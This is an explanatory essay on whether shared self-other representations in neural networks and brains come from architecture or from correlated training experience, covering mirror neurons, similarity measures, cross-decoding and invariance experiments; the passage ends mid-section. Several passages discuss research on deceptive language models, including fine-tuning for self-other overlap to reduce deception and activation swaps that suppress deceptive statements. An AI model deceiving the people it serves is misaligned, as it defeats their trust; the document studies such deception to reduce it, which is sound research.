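# Do shared self-other representations in neural networks come from architecture or from training experience?

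## What is a shared self-other representation, and how is it measured?

Brains and artificial neural networks often use similar internal activity to represent their own actions and states and those of others. The best-known biological case is the mirror neuron, a nerve cell that fires both when a monkey picks up food and when the monkey watches a person do so. Researchers have looked for the same kind of overlap in artificial networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Some now train such models to have this overlap, hoping to make them less deceptive.

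Researchers do not yet know why the overlap arises. A network's design might make it unavoidable, whatever the network learns. Or the network might learn it from experience, because its own actions and similar actions by others tend to occur together. Testing either idea requires defining and measuring overlap, and both are harder than they seem.

### Inside a neural network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that leaves positive totals unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons form layers. The first layer takes the network's input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output.

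*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) describes some small networks, each trained to steer an agent (a simulated character) across a flat surface. One of these networks takes in ten numbers, passes them through two layers of 64 neurons, and outputs two numbers that set the agent's velocity. Six of the inputs give the positions of a goal and two landmarks, two give the position of another agent, and two signal whether that other agent has reached the wrong landmark. A network's input code is the way its inputs represent self and other. Here, every position is measured relative to the agent, so the inputs include coordinates for the other agent but none for the agent itself. Language models are much larger and take in words, which they first turn into lists of numbers, but their layers work on the same principle.

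A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as an action or a belief. In a layer of 64 artificial neurons, it is a list of 64 numbers, or equivalently an arrow in 64-dimensional space. In a brain, the list would be the firing rates of nerve cells, but a brain scanner records only the pooled activity of the huge number of cells in each small block of tissue, called a voxel.

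Weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them. In gradient descent, a formula called the loss, $L$, measures how bad the output is. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and the training program moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Millions of such steps can turn a random network into a useful one. Reinforcement learning suits tasks for which nobody can supply the right answers. The agent acts, its surroundings return a number called the reward, and training changes the weights so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Neither procedure normally dictates what the middle layers should look like. Any pattern that lowers the loss or raises the reward will do, and so the only way to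 find out whether a network represents itself and others alike is to look inside.

### Three meanings of overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues define self-other overlap, roughly, as how similarly a model represents itself and others in similar contexts. This definition leaves open how the representations must be similar, and researchers use "self-other overlap" to mean at least three different things.

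One is a shared concept, meaning a single code for "grasping" or "on the left" that applies to both oneself and others. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks location, while 21 patients steered a circle across a screen after fleeing prey. They trained a classifier to tell left from right using activity tied to the patient's own circle. When they applied it to activity tied to the prey without retraining, it scored 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5, so "left" had a similar code for both. But activity for the two varied mostly along different directions. The ten directions that accounted for 70.7% of the variation in the maps of the patient's own position accounted for only 12.4% in the maps of the prey's.

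Shared feeling or value is a stronger condition, which requires that the activity accompanying one's own pain or reward also occur when the pain or reward is someone else's. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) found 59 neurons that responded when a rat witnessed another rat receiving shocks, and 28 of them also responded when a laser hurt the witness itself. A shared concept does not imply shared feeling. For example, two chess players have the same concept of losing a queen but feel very differently about it depending on whose queen it is.

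The phrase can also mean a failure to tell self from other. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart self-other distinction. Blending the two can help with imitation, according to *The Transdiagnostic Relevance of Self-Other Distinction to Psychiatry*, but it is associated with errors about other people's minds when their states differ from one's own. For instance, someone who is sad may misjudge a person who is happy, an error that *Mothers are more egocentric towards their own child's bodily feelings* calls egocentricity bias. Carauleanu and colleagues test language models for a similar confusion with a story in which the model and a character called Bob saw the same object in different places. The model has to state where Bob thinks the object is. If it had merged Bob with itself, it would give the place where it saw the object.

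Empathy researchers carefully distinguish feeling with another from mistaking oneself for another. On one account in *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing*, catching someone's distress is only emotional contagion, and empathy also requires a "tag" that marks the distress as the other person's. Carrillo and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that their rats have empathy in this sense.

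Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, scanned people who report feeling pain when they see others in pain, and people who do not. Cues announced a shock either to the participant or to the experimenter. Using activity in pain-related regions, a classifier could tell self trials from other trials well above chance in both groups, but less accurately in the people who feel others' pain. The above-chance accuracy is not very surprising, since participants really received their own shocks but only believed that the experimenter was being shocked. The difference between the groups is more informative, and suggests that feeling others' pain somewhat blurs the distinction between self and other without removing it.

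### Distance and angle

The most direct measure of overlap is the mean squared error between two lists of activations. For a self case $s$ and an other case $o$ in a layer of $n$ neurons,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Carauleanu and colleagues compute this error for pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except for the person. In one, "you" intend to steal an object, and in the other, Bob does. Their training method, SOO fine-tuning, penalises the error. The choice of pairs matters a good deal because "you" and "Bob" differ in grammar as well as in whom they refer to, and a language model's activity on the word "you" may not be its representation of itself. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) raises a similar objection, that the method depends on identifying the self- and other-representations correctly.

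Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(s,o) = \frac{\sum_i s_i o_i}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert o\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A network can distinguish itself from others even when its activations for the two overlap heavily. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (3, 1, 0.5) when the network itself grasps something and (3, 1, −0.5) when someone else does. The cosine similarity is 9.75 / 10.25, or about 0.95. But if the third neuron is positive whenever the network acts and negative whenever someone else does, its sign separates self from other, and the next layer can use that sign. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the cosine can be even higher when only a few of them consistently differ.

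The squared error for the same pair is 1/3. If every activation shrinks tenfold, to (0.3, 0.1, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.1, −0.05), the error falls to 1/300, while the cosine stays at 0.95 and the sign of the third neuron still separates the cases perfectly. The network's output stays the same if the weights of the next layer also grow tenfold. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the general rule that uniform scaling leaves angles unchanged and multiplies distances by the scaling factor, so squared distances change by the square of that factor. A fall in squared error alone is therefore not evidence of greater overlap. A researcher would need to show that the error fell relative to the size of the activations or the error between unrelated prompts.

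The same problem affects comparisons between parts of one model. Before any retraining of Gemma-2-27B-it, a language model from Google, Carauleanu and colleagues measured an average error of 0.527 across one type of layer and 11 across another. We can't tell from these figures which type of layer has more overlap unless we also know the typical size of the activations in each.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a good measure of similarity should ignore both uniform scaling and rotation. Ignoring scaling favours cosine here. Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two separate networks, whose neurons come in no common order. The case for it is weaker when comparing self and other inside a single network, because later layers respond to particular directions. If the code for others is a rotated copy of the code for self, it may be useless to a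 layer that has learned to use only the self version. In the hippocampal maps of Chericoni and colleagues, self and prey lay in mostly separate directions, but a linear formula could partly predict one map from the other, so whether they count as "the same representation" depends on which differences the measure ignores.

Cosine can also mislead, because in many language models the arrows for all texts lie in a narrow cone, so any two have a high cosine. This property is called anisotropy. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of about 0.99 between sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, and reports 0.9999 for the internal states of a newer one, Mamba-130M. The cause is often a few neurons with very large values, which *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls rogue dimensions. In the three-neuron example, suppose (1, 3, −0.5) represents someone else pushing.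 Its cosine with the network's own grasping is 0.56, suitably low for a different act by a different person. If we add a fourth neuron whose activation is always 30, that cosine rises to 0.995.

By this standard, a self-other cosine of 0.95 in a language model could be lower than the cosine for two sentences picked at random. It can be interpreted only against a baseline, such as the cosine between unrelated prompts, or between a prompt about Bob and the same prompt about Alice. Correcting for the uneven spread of the vectors also helps. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen models that turn text into vectors. In the nine with the most uneven spread, a measure based on the rank order of the numbers in each vector matched the reference judgements of similarity clearly better than cosine did. Removing the few dominant directions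 recovered most of the accuracy that cosine had lost.

### Cross-decoding

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activity. In cross-decoding, researchers train a probe on self cases and test it on cases involving others. If a probe trained to distinguish one's own grasping from one's own pushing also distinguishes the same actions in other people, the codes for self and other have something in common. In the three-neuron layer, the rule "grasping if the first number exceeds the second" passes this test perfectly, even though the third neuron still marks who is acting.

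The test is stricter than a search for shared activity. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) illustrate the difference in *Multivariate cross-classification*. A brain region may be active both when a person sees an apple or a banana and when the person touches one. A probe may tell the two fruits apart in each condition, yet a probe trained on sight may fail on touch, because the region may hold two intermingled sets of cells, one for each sense. They describe a 2008 experiment in which Dinstein and colleagues found this pattern for self and other. Participants made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. One region of the parietal cortex carried information about the gesture in both conditions, but probes trained on one condition failed on the other.

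Studies of pain disagree on whether brain patterns transfer between a person's own pain and pain the person observes. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested one brain-wide pattern that tracks a person's own pain and derived another that tracks observed pain. Each pattern distinguished high from low pain of its own kind in every participant but performed at chance on the other kind. Li and colleagues, however, found some transfer in both directions, and *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* reports transfer in ordinary participants and more of it in altruists. A difference in tasks may partly explain the conflict. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether the patterns could distinguish levels of pain, while Li and colleagues tested only whether they could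 detect its presence, for which a signal of general unpleasantness or alarm might be enough.

The result can also depend on which condition the decoder is trained on and which it is tested on. Carrillo and colleagues trained a decoder on 69 neurons while rats witnessed shocks, then used it to estimate the intensity of the rats' own pain. Its estimates correlated with the actual intensity at 0.66. A decoder trained on the rats' own pain failed on witnessed shocks (0.13). When they kept only the 11 neurons that responded in both conditions, transfer worked in both directions. A minority of the cells carried the shared code, and the decoder trained on the rats' own pain had relied on others. Because the two directions can give different results, Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both, so that nobody can pick the better one.

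Successful transfer does not prove that two codes are the same. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* argues that the method can find an invariant code where none exists, and supports this with scans of the visual cortex. A probe can transfer if the codes share just enough structure to put examples on the correct side of its decision boundary. A score well below chance does not show that the codes are unrelated, either. The left-right classifier of Chericoni and colleagues scored 0.32 on the prey that the patient was not chasing, which means it reliably reversed left and right.

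### Swapping activations

Probes show what information is present in a layer, but not whether the network uses it. To test for use causally, the experimenter runs the network on a case about someone else, replaces chosen activations with values recorded from the matching self case, and checks whether the output changes to the one for self. In the three-neuron layer, the experimenter would change only the third number, from −0.5 to 0.5. If the output changes from "she is grasping" to "I am grasping", the network was using that neuron to distinguish self from other. If nothing changes, the network wasn't using that difference, at least for that output.

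Overwriting activations can also disrupt the model's processing, so the test needs controls. In its main experiment, *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of how language models come to produce deceptive statements, replaces activations at selected points in a deceptive run with activations from honest text. The control uses activations from other, unrelated deceptive runs instead. If the control suppressed the deception just as well, the honest content of the replacement would not explain the effect. A study of self and other could use the same kind of control by swapping in activations from a case about a third person.

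Experimenters cannot overwrite a brain's activity so precisely, and usually have to silence a region instead. Carrillo and colleagues injected a drug that shuts down the area where they had found mirror neurons that respond to pain. The treated rats froze much less than untreated rats when another rat received shocks, but froze just as much when they heard a tone they had learned to fear. The area therefore contributes to a rat's reaction to another's distress. However, the drug silenced every cell in the area, not only the mirror neurons, so the experiment cannot show that the shared code itself produced the freezing.

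## What do the two explanations claim, and what evidence would separate them?

Every trained network has both an architecture and a training history, so the two explanations can be tested only if each is stated precisely enough to predict which networks should have self-other overlap, and when.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let $x$ be a situation, such as "I grasp the cup while she watches", and let $x'$ be the same situation with the roles swapped. Write $h_w(x)$ for the activity of one layer when the network has weights $w$. The layer has built-in invariance if

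$$h_w(x') = h_w(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } w.$$

This is a claim about design because it applies to every $w$. Such a layer has the overlap before training starts, and training cannot remove it.

Learned overlap is the weaker claim that $h_w(x')$ is close to $h_w(x)$ only for the weights that certain kinds of training produce, and perhaps only in situations like those in the training data. "Close" means closer than the activities for two unrelated situations are to each other.

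A single neuron can illustrate the difference between the two explanations. Suppose its input $a$ is 1 when the network itself grasps an object, and its input $b$ is 1 when someone else does. If the architecture gives both inputs the same weight, the activation is $wa + wb$, so swapping self and other changes nothing, whatever $w$ is. If each input has its own weight, the activation is $w_1a + w_2b$, which is the same for self and other only when $w_1 = w_2$. Training can make these weights equal, and later training can make them unequal again.

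Equivariance is a looser property than invariance. The swap may change the activity, but it must always do so by the same rule $P$:

$$h_w(x') = P\,h_w(x)$$

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which $P$ leaves every activation unchanged. In the three-neuron layer described earlier, only the sign of the third activation differed between self and other. If swapping self and other always flips that sign and changes nothing else, the whole layer is equivariant and its first two neurons are invariant. This is more plausible in a useful network than a fully invariant layer, which would carry no information about who is acting. But equivariance does not guarantee that the codes for self and other overlap. If a layer has one neuron for the agent's own grasping and another for everyone else's, the swap exchanges their activations, so the layer is equivariant even though the two codes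 share nothing.

Equivariance can also be built in or learned. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) contrasts built-in equivariance, which holds "regardless of the values of the learned weights", with equivariance that a network learns from data.

### Five sources of overlap

"Design" and "experience" between them cover at least five things that could make self and other look alike inside a network.

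The input code can make self and other representations shared before the network computes anything. If the input records that someone grasped a cup but not who, the self and other cases are the same input, and any network will respond to them identically. An input code can also make sharing harder. In the small steering network of Carauleanu and colleagues, all positions are relative to the agent. If the two agents trade places, the other's position changes from $p$ to $-p$, and a landmark's position changes from $l$ to $l - p$. The network receives different numbers, and nothing in the code forces its activity to match across the two cases.

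Wiring can make the representations of self and other overlap by passing both inputs through the same weights, as in the neuron with one shared weight. Wiring and input code both count as built-in invariance because their effect holds whatever values the weights take.

In the standard case of learned overlap, the overlap comes from correlated experience. According to the associative account of mirror neurons, for example, a monkey learns to link the sight of grasping with the movement because it sees its own hand whenever it grasps.

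An explicit training penalty, as in SOO fine-tuning, also changes the weights, so its result counts as learned. But it doesn't require self-related and other-related events to occur together, because the loss rewards similarity directly. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several scientific models trained in the same way, with added loss terms that encourage equivariance. Overlap produced by a penalty shows that a network can have shared representations, but not that they would arise without the penalty.

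Pressure to compress is harder to attribute to either architecture or training. A network that tracks ten actions, each done by itself or by someone else, needs twenty neurons if it uses one for every combination, but only eleven if it uses one per action and one more for who is acting. Sharing action codes between self and other therefore helps a network that is short of neurons. The shortage is part of the design, but it doesn't guarantee overlap for every setting of the weights, and what gets merged depends on the data and the task. Sharing saves neurons as long as the actions of self and other have the same structure, even if they never act at the same time. The idea has some theoretical support. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) cites work by Charvin and colleagues that connects equivariance to optimal compression. The AI researcher Beren Millidge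 bases an account of empathy on a similar argument.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If the overlap is built in | If correlated experience produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure an untrained network | Overlap is already complete | Little overlap beyond what similar inputs produce |
| Keep the design, change the training statistics | No change | Overlap depends on how often self and other events match |
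| Keep the data, change the design | Overlap goes when the responsible feature goes | Overlap survives in any design that can learn it |
| Train on reversed pairings | Own grasping still overlaps with others' grasping | Own grasping comes to overlap with, say, others' pushing |
| Continue training after the correlation ends | No change | Overlap can fade |

Computer vision researchers have used versions of these tests to study a simpler question, whether a network represents an object the same way wherever the object appears in an image.

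Convolution is the built-in solution. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across the image, using the same weights everywhere, so if a cup moves to the right, the activity it causes moves with it, which is called equivariance. Many of these networks then pool the results, keeping only the largest or the average activation across positions, which should give invariance.

The learned solution goes back to Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, who showed a network sequences of shifting patterns. As Rolls and Milward (2000) explain, the learning rule includes a decaying trace of the cell's earlier activity. In a simple version, the weight from input $u_i$ changes at time $t$ by

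$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\bar{y}_t\,u_{i,t}, \qquad \bar{y}_t = (1-\delta)\,y_t + \delta\,\bar{y}_{t-1}$$

where $y_t$ is the neuron's current activation, $\bar{y}_t$ is the trace and $\delta$ sets how slowly it fades. Suppose a neuron responds to a line on the left, and the line then moves to the middle. The trace is still high, so the connections from the middle grow stronger, and eventually the neuron responds to the line in both places. The rule relies only on the fact that views of one object tend to follow each other in time. That makes it a close relative of correlated experience in the self-other case.

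A mechanism that is part of the architecture in an artificial network may have to be learned in a brain. Leveille and Hannagan point out in *Learning Spatial Invariance with the Trace Rule in Nonuniform Distributions* that pooling works only if the connections from similar cells at different positions are about equally strong. A programmer can set them equal, but it is unclear how a brain would learn equal strengths when objects appear in some places more often than others. The same difficulty applies to any theory that a brain handles self and other with "the same weights".

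### Untrained networks

Convolutional networks have much less built-in invariance to translation than their design suggests. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven of them to recognise objects at one location and tested them on the same objects elsewhere. Without earlier training on other images, only one, DenseNet-121, did consistently well. One reason is that these networks skip positions between layers to save computation, which disrupts the equivariance of convolution. Pooling over the whole image gave nearly complete invariance in VGG16 but not in ResNet-50, and Biscione and Bowers could not identify why. Inferring built-in invariance from a diagram of the network is therefore risky.

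Biscione and Bowers also compared internal activity, using a score that corrects for the baseline problem with cosine similarity:

$$I = \frac{T - U}{1 - U}$$

Here $T$ is the average cosine between an object and a shifted copy of it, and $U$ is the average cosine between an object and a shifted copy of a different object. The score is 1 if shifting makes no difference, and 0 if an object is, on average, no more similar to its own shifted copy than to that of a different object. The score was below 0.2 in almost all untrained networks. After training on objects shifted all over the image, it was near 1, and it averaged 0.83 on kinds of objects the networks had not trained on.

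This score would suit self-other overlap well. In the three-neuron example, the cosine is 0.95 for another's grasping and 0.56 for another's pushing, so $I$ is about 0.89. Adding the constant fourth neuron raises both cosines above 0.99 but leaves $I$ at 0.89.

Without such a correction, an untrained network can look perfectly invariant because it responds in nearly the same way to everything. Schlesinger and colleagues found this error in an existing measure when they compared four networks on clouds of points that could be rotated. The measure ranked the untrained network as the most equivariant and the one with built-in equivariance as the least. A measure based on the pattern of similarities between examples ranked them correctly. It gave an equivariance error of 0 for the built-in network, 0.009 for a network trained with rotated copies, 0.042 for one trained without them and 0.46 for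 the untrained one. Training without rotated copies was therefore enough to remove most of the error. Similarly, a rise in self-other overlap during training doesn't show that matched experience caused it, and the experimenter has to vary the matching to test that.

Overlap is harder to interpret in newborn animals than in untrained artificial networks. An untrained network usually has random weights, so any strong overlap in it must come from the input code or the wiring. A newborn's brain already has connections shaped by evolution. Those connections could produce overlap at birth that later disappears with experience, and such overlap would not be built-in invariance as defined here.

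### Changing the data or the design

The amount of training matters less than whether the same object appears in different places. Biscione and Bowers divided the image area into nine regions and showed a network only two letters in each. Although the training images covered every region, no single letter appeared in all of them, and the network recognised letters only in the regions where it had been shown them. If representations of self and other work the same way, a network that watched many actions and performed many others would not develop overlapping representations unless it both watched and performed the same actions.

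Other studies also found that training has a large effect. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, mattered more than the choice of architecture. *SEIS* (2026), which scores equivariance from 0 to 1, reports about 0.62 for a network trained with augmentation and 0.45 for the same network without it. Augmentation is only a rough stand-in for correlated experience, because the trainer gives both versions of an image the same label, whereas an animal watching its own hand must rely on timing alone.

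A network's design greatly affects which symmetries it can easily learn from the same data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify clouds of points. The transformers needed few altered copies of the clouds to learn to ignore shifts and changes of scale, and more to learn to ignore rotations. They did much worse with transformations that change angles, such as shearing, even after many copies. This is partly because a transformer compares points by a kind of inner product, which stays the same when all the points rotate together. A simpler design called DeepSets, trained on shifted clouds, did little better than guessing when the shifts were larger than those in training. Neither design guaranteed invariance to shifts or rotations, so the networks had to learn it from the data.

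A network's performance is a poor guide to where its symmetry came from. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) found that built-in equivariance made better use of limited data, but that data augmentation could close the gap given enough passes through the data. At any fixed computation budget, the built-in version still performed better. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), augmentation sometimes outperformed the built-in version when data were scarce. Behavior in unfamiliar conditions is a better clue, though not a decisive one. Built-in invariance holds for every input, whereas *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that learned equivariance weakens on images unlike the training data. However, the transformers of Santos-Escriche and colleagues stayed largely invariant to shifts, rotations and scalings beyond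 the range they had trained on.

### Reversing and withdrawing the correlation

If a brain learns from timing which views belong together, misleading timing should make it associate the wrong views. *Learning and disrupting invariance in visual recognition with a temporal association rule* (2012) reports that several experiments have disrupted invariance in this way, both in what people perceive and in the responses of single cells. A self-other version of these experiments would pair one's own grasping with the sight of others pushing.

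If the two then come to share a code, that layer did not have built-in invariance. But the result doesn't show where the original overlap came from, because retraining could also overwrite an overlap that came from compression or from inherited connections. Behaviour alone can also mislead, because a network may learn the reversed response in its later layers while an earlier layer still treats self and other identically.

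Forcing the wrong symmetry on a network, however, can increase the amount of data it needs. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, used points on a ring whose correct labels repeated at regular angles. One network averaged its output over rotations that matched the repeats, and another averaged over the same number of rotations at the wrong angle. The mismatched network needed more data than a network with no constraint. Adly describes the study as exploratory, but this was its clearest finding. A network with built-in self-other overlap should have similar difficulty when a task requires it to treat self and other differently, while a network that had learned the overlap could unlearn it.

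Learned invariance can also fade once training stops supporting it. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on objects at every location until they were at least 95% accurate, then trained them further on the same objects at one location. When they retested the networks at every location, accuracy had fallen to about 80%. This loss is not inevitable, since a network trained on shifted letters and then on digits at one location still recognised 97% of shifted digits.

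The neuron with two weights shows why overlap may survive later training. Once $w_1 = w_2$, training that treats self and other alike changes both weights equally, so they stay equal. Training only on the network's own actions changes $w_1$ but not $w_2$. Later training can therefore distinguish built-in from learned overlap only if it treats self and other differently and enough of it reaches the weights that produce the overlap.

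### When design and experience interact

Some researchers doubt that the contributions of architecture and experience can be separated. In 2014 a group of psychologists argued that mirror neurons come from associative learning rather than genetic adaptation. *Mirror representations innate versus determined by experience* (Giese, 2014) responded with an argument from learning theory. Giese thought it unlikely that genes specify every detail of such a representation, but argued that learning something so complex reliably probably requires the right combination of plasticity, generalisation and anatomical constraints.

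The vision results support this. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues removed the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, a small transformer could no longer both ignore shifts and classify the shapes correctly. With those connections and shifted training data, it could do both. Because the network needed both the connections and the data, its invariance can't be divided into a percentage from each.

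The line between design and training can depend on what counts as part of the network. Adly trained an ordinary network on all the rotated copies of each point, averaging its outputs over the copies. When tested on single points, it did worse than a network with built-in symmetry. When it also averaged over the copies during testing, the two networks gave identical results because they were doing the same calculation. The averaging step is part of the design if it counts as part of the network; otherwise, it is part of the procedure.

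The objection that design and experience interact weakens the hope of finding a single explanation more than it weakens the tests. A network that lacks the overlap under even one setting of its weights refutes built-in invariance, however much design and experience interact elsewhere. An experimenter can also train two designs on two sets of data and see which of the four combinations produce the overlap. Catmur, Press and colleagues (2014) made a similar point in *Mirror neurons* when they answered their critics, most of whom had offered further possibilities rather than data. They wrote that the debate had plenty of ideas and now needed system-level theories and careful experiments.

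## Can correlated experience create and reverse mirror responses?

In 1992, neuroscientists recording from single brain cells in macaque monkeys discovered mirror neurons by accident. The cells were in area F5 of the premotor cortex, a region that helps to plan movements, and later studies found more in the parietal cortex. Mirror neurons probably make up fewer than 20% of the cells in these areas (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014, *Mirror neurons: From origin to function*).

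Mirror neurons differ in how closely the seen and performed actions match. Some respond to only one action, such as a grip between thumb and forefinger, whether the monkey sees it or performs it. Others fire when the monkey uses that grip and when it sees any of several ways of grasping. Logically related mirror neurons respond to one action when the monkey sees it and a different action when the monkey performs it. For example, one might fire when the monkey sees an experimenter put food on a table and when the monkey picks the food up.

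Mirror neurons seem to represent "my action" and "your action" in the same way, as the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2009) put it. It is not obvious how a cell could come to do this. When a monkey grasps a nut, its brain sends commands to the muscles and receives sensations from the skin and joints. When it watches another monkey grasp a nut, its brain receives only an image, usually from a different angle, and nothing in the image resembles the commands. Facial expressions are even harder to explain, because people can't see their own faces without a mirror.

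### How a motor neuron could become a mirror neuron

Heyes proposed that ordinary associative learning, the kind that leads a dog to expect food when it hears a bell, solves this problem. *Where do mirror neurons come from?* summarises the account in three stages. At first, some cells in the visual system respond to the sight of particular actions, and other cells, in the premotor and parietal cortex, help to produce actions. The connections between the two groups are weak and unsystematic, so the visual cell for grasping may happen to be linked more strongly to the motor cell for pushing than to the one for grasping. Then the animal repeatedly sees and performs the same action at about the same time, which activates the matching cells together and strengthens the connection between them. Eventually the sight of grasping alone makes the motor cell for grasping fire, and that cell has become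 a mirror neuron.

In this account, genes still lay out the visual and motor areas and provide the capacity to learn, but they do not specify which sight goes with which movement.

This kind of learning requires both contiguity, meaning that the two events happen close together in time, and contingency, meaning that one event predicts the other. A monkey blinks so often that its blinks coincide with the sight of almost every action, but it is no more likely to blink when it sees another monkey grasping than when it doesn't. The sight of grasping should therefore not become linked to blinking.

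The covariance rule is a simple formula with this property. Let $s$ be 1 when the sensory neuron is active and 0 when it is not, let $m$ do the same for the motor neuron, and let $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{m}$ be their averages over time. At each moment the connection changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(s-\bar{s})(m-\bar{m}),$$

and over many moments the average change is

$$\eta\,\big[P(s\text{ and }m) - P(s)\,P(m)\big].$$

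The link grows if seeing and doing coincide more often than they would by chance, and shrinks if they coincide less often. Suppose that in 20 out of 100 moments, an infant both sees and performs a grasp. In 10 the infant only sees a grasp, in 10 the infant only performs a grasp, and in 60 the infant does neither. Seeing and doing each have a rate of 0.30, so they would coincide by chance at a rate of 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The actual rate is 0.20, so the link grows. The table compares this case with two others in which seeing and doing are just as common but coincide less.

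| Both | Seeing only | Doing only | Neither | Joint rate minus chance | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11 | Strengthens |
| 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 | No change |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 | Weakens |

In the middle row, there is no contingency between seeing a grasp and performing one. The infant performs a grasp in 9 of the 30 moments when it sees one and in 21 of the 70 when it doesn't. Both fractions are 0.3, so seeing a grasp doesn't help predict whether the infant is performing one. A rule based on contiguity alone would still strengthen the link each of the 9 times the two coincide.

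In 2004, Christian Keysers and David Perrett proposed a model closely related to Heyes's. It builds on Hebbian learning, the idea that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when they are active together. Whether the two accounts differ depends on what "Hebbian" means. If the term covers contingency (how well one event predicts another) as well as contiguity (how close together they occur), Cook and colleagues see little difference, except that later versions of Keysers and Perrett's model put more weight on infants watching their own hands and less on social interaction. If it means contiguity alone, they argue, the brain would form many "junk associations" between actions that happened to coincide. They also cite an experiment in which training changed people's mirror responses only when seeing an action predicted performing it.

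### Where the correlation comes from

The most reliable source of matched experience is one's own body. Infants spend much of their waking time watching their hands move, and the sight of a moving hand correlates almost perfectly with the command to move it. Direct self-observation can't explain mirror responses to facial expressions, though. For these, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, point to mirrors and other people. Adults imitate infants, and people often react the same way to the same event, as spectators do at a sports match. Dancing and training together also provide matched experience.

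Sound can link seeing an action with doing it, even when the two never happen at the same time. If a person's own lip-smacking makes the same noise as someone else's, they hear that noise sometimes while making the movement and sometimes while seeing it, and the noise can come to connect the two.

Whether this is enough experience is an empirical question. Cook and colleagues cite studies in which caregivers playing face to face with infants imitated them about once a minute on average, and others in which infants learned in a few trials that an action had a particular effect. These findings make fast learning plausible, but they come from humans. Most direct recordings of mirror neurons come from laboratory monkeys, and Cook and colleagues complain that the studies do not report what those monkeys saw and did as they grew up.

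The same reasoning could extend to feelings. In *Through the looking glass*, Catmur, Gillmeister and colleagues (2008) suggest that a shared response to pain could arise from being in pain while seeing others in pain. On that view, the neurons that Carrillo and colleagues found in rats would depend on the rats having had this kind of experience.

### Mirror neurons for pliers and tearing paper

Some mirror neurons respond to things that no ancestor of today's monkeys could have encountered, so at least these responses must depend on learning. After experimenters had used tools to pass food to monkeys, recordings revealed neurons that fired when the monkeys saw someone grasping with pliers. Others respond to the sounds of actions such as tearing paper, crumpling plastic and striking metal on metal. Cook and colleagues note that many of these cells respond more to the tool or the sound than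 to the sight of a bare hand doing the same job.

Logically related neurons, which respond to seeing one action and to performing a different but related one, also fit the associative account well. A laboratory monkey often sees a person put down food just before the monkey reaches for it, so the sight of placing predicts the act of grasping. Associative learning should link the two as readily as it links matching actions. There is no obvious reason why a mechanism that evolved to copy the other's action into the observer's brain would link them.

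Other findings are harder to interpret. Some mirror neurons respond differently to the same grasp depending on whether the actor is about to eat the food or place it in a container. Many researchers have concluded from this that the neurons represent the actor's intention. But in the clearest experiments, a plastic cup was present only when the actor was going to place the food. Cook and colleagues suggest that the cup acted as a context that selected between two learned links. They compare this with a 1990 experiment in which rats learned that a tone meant an electric shock in a chamber with one scent and food in a chamber with another. The tone made them search for food in the second chamber but still made them freeze in the first. The comparison shows that associative learning could produce the neurons' behaviour, but it does not rule out a representation of intention.

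### Retraining people

If correlated experience creates mirror responses, enough mismatched experience should reverse them. In 2007, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested this by applying a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls the hand. The pulse makes the hand muscles twitch, and the size of each twitch shows how ready that muscle was to move. Normally, watching someone move their index or little finger makes the muscle of the same finger twitch more in the viewer.

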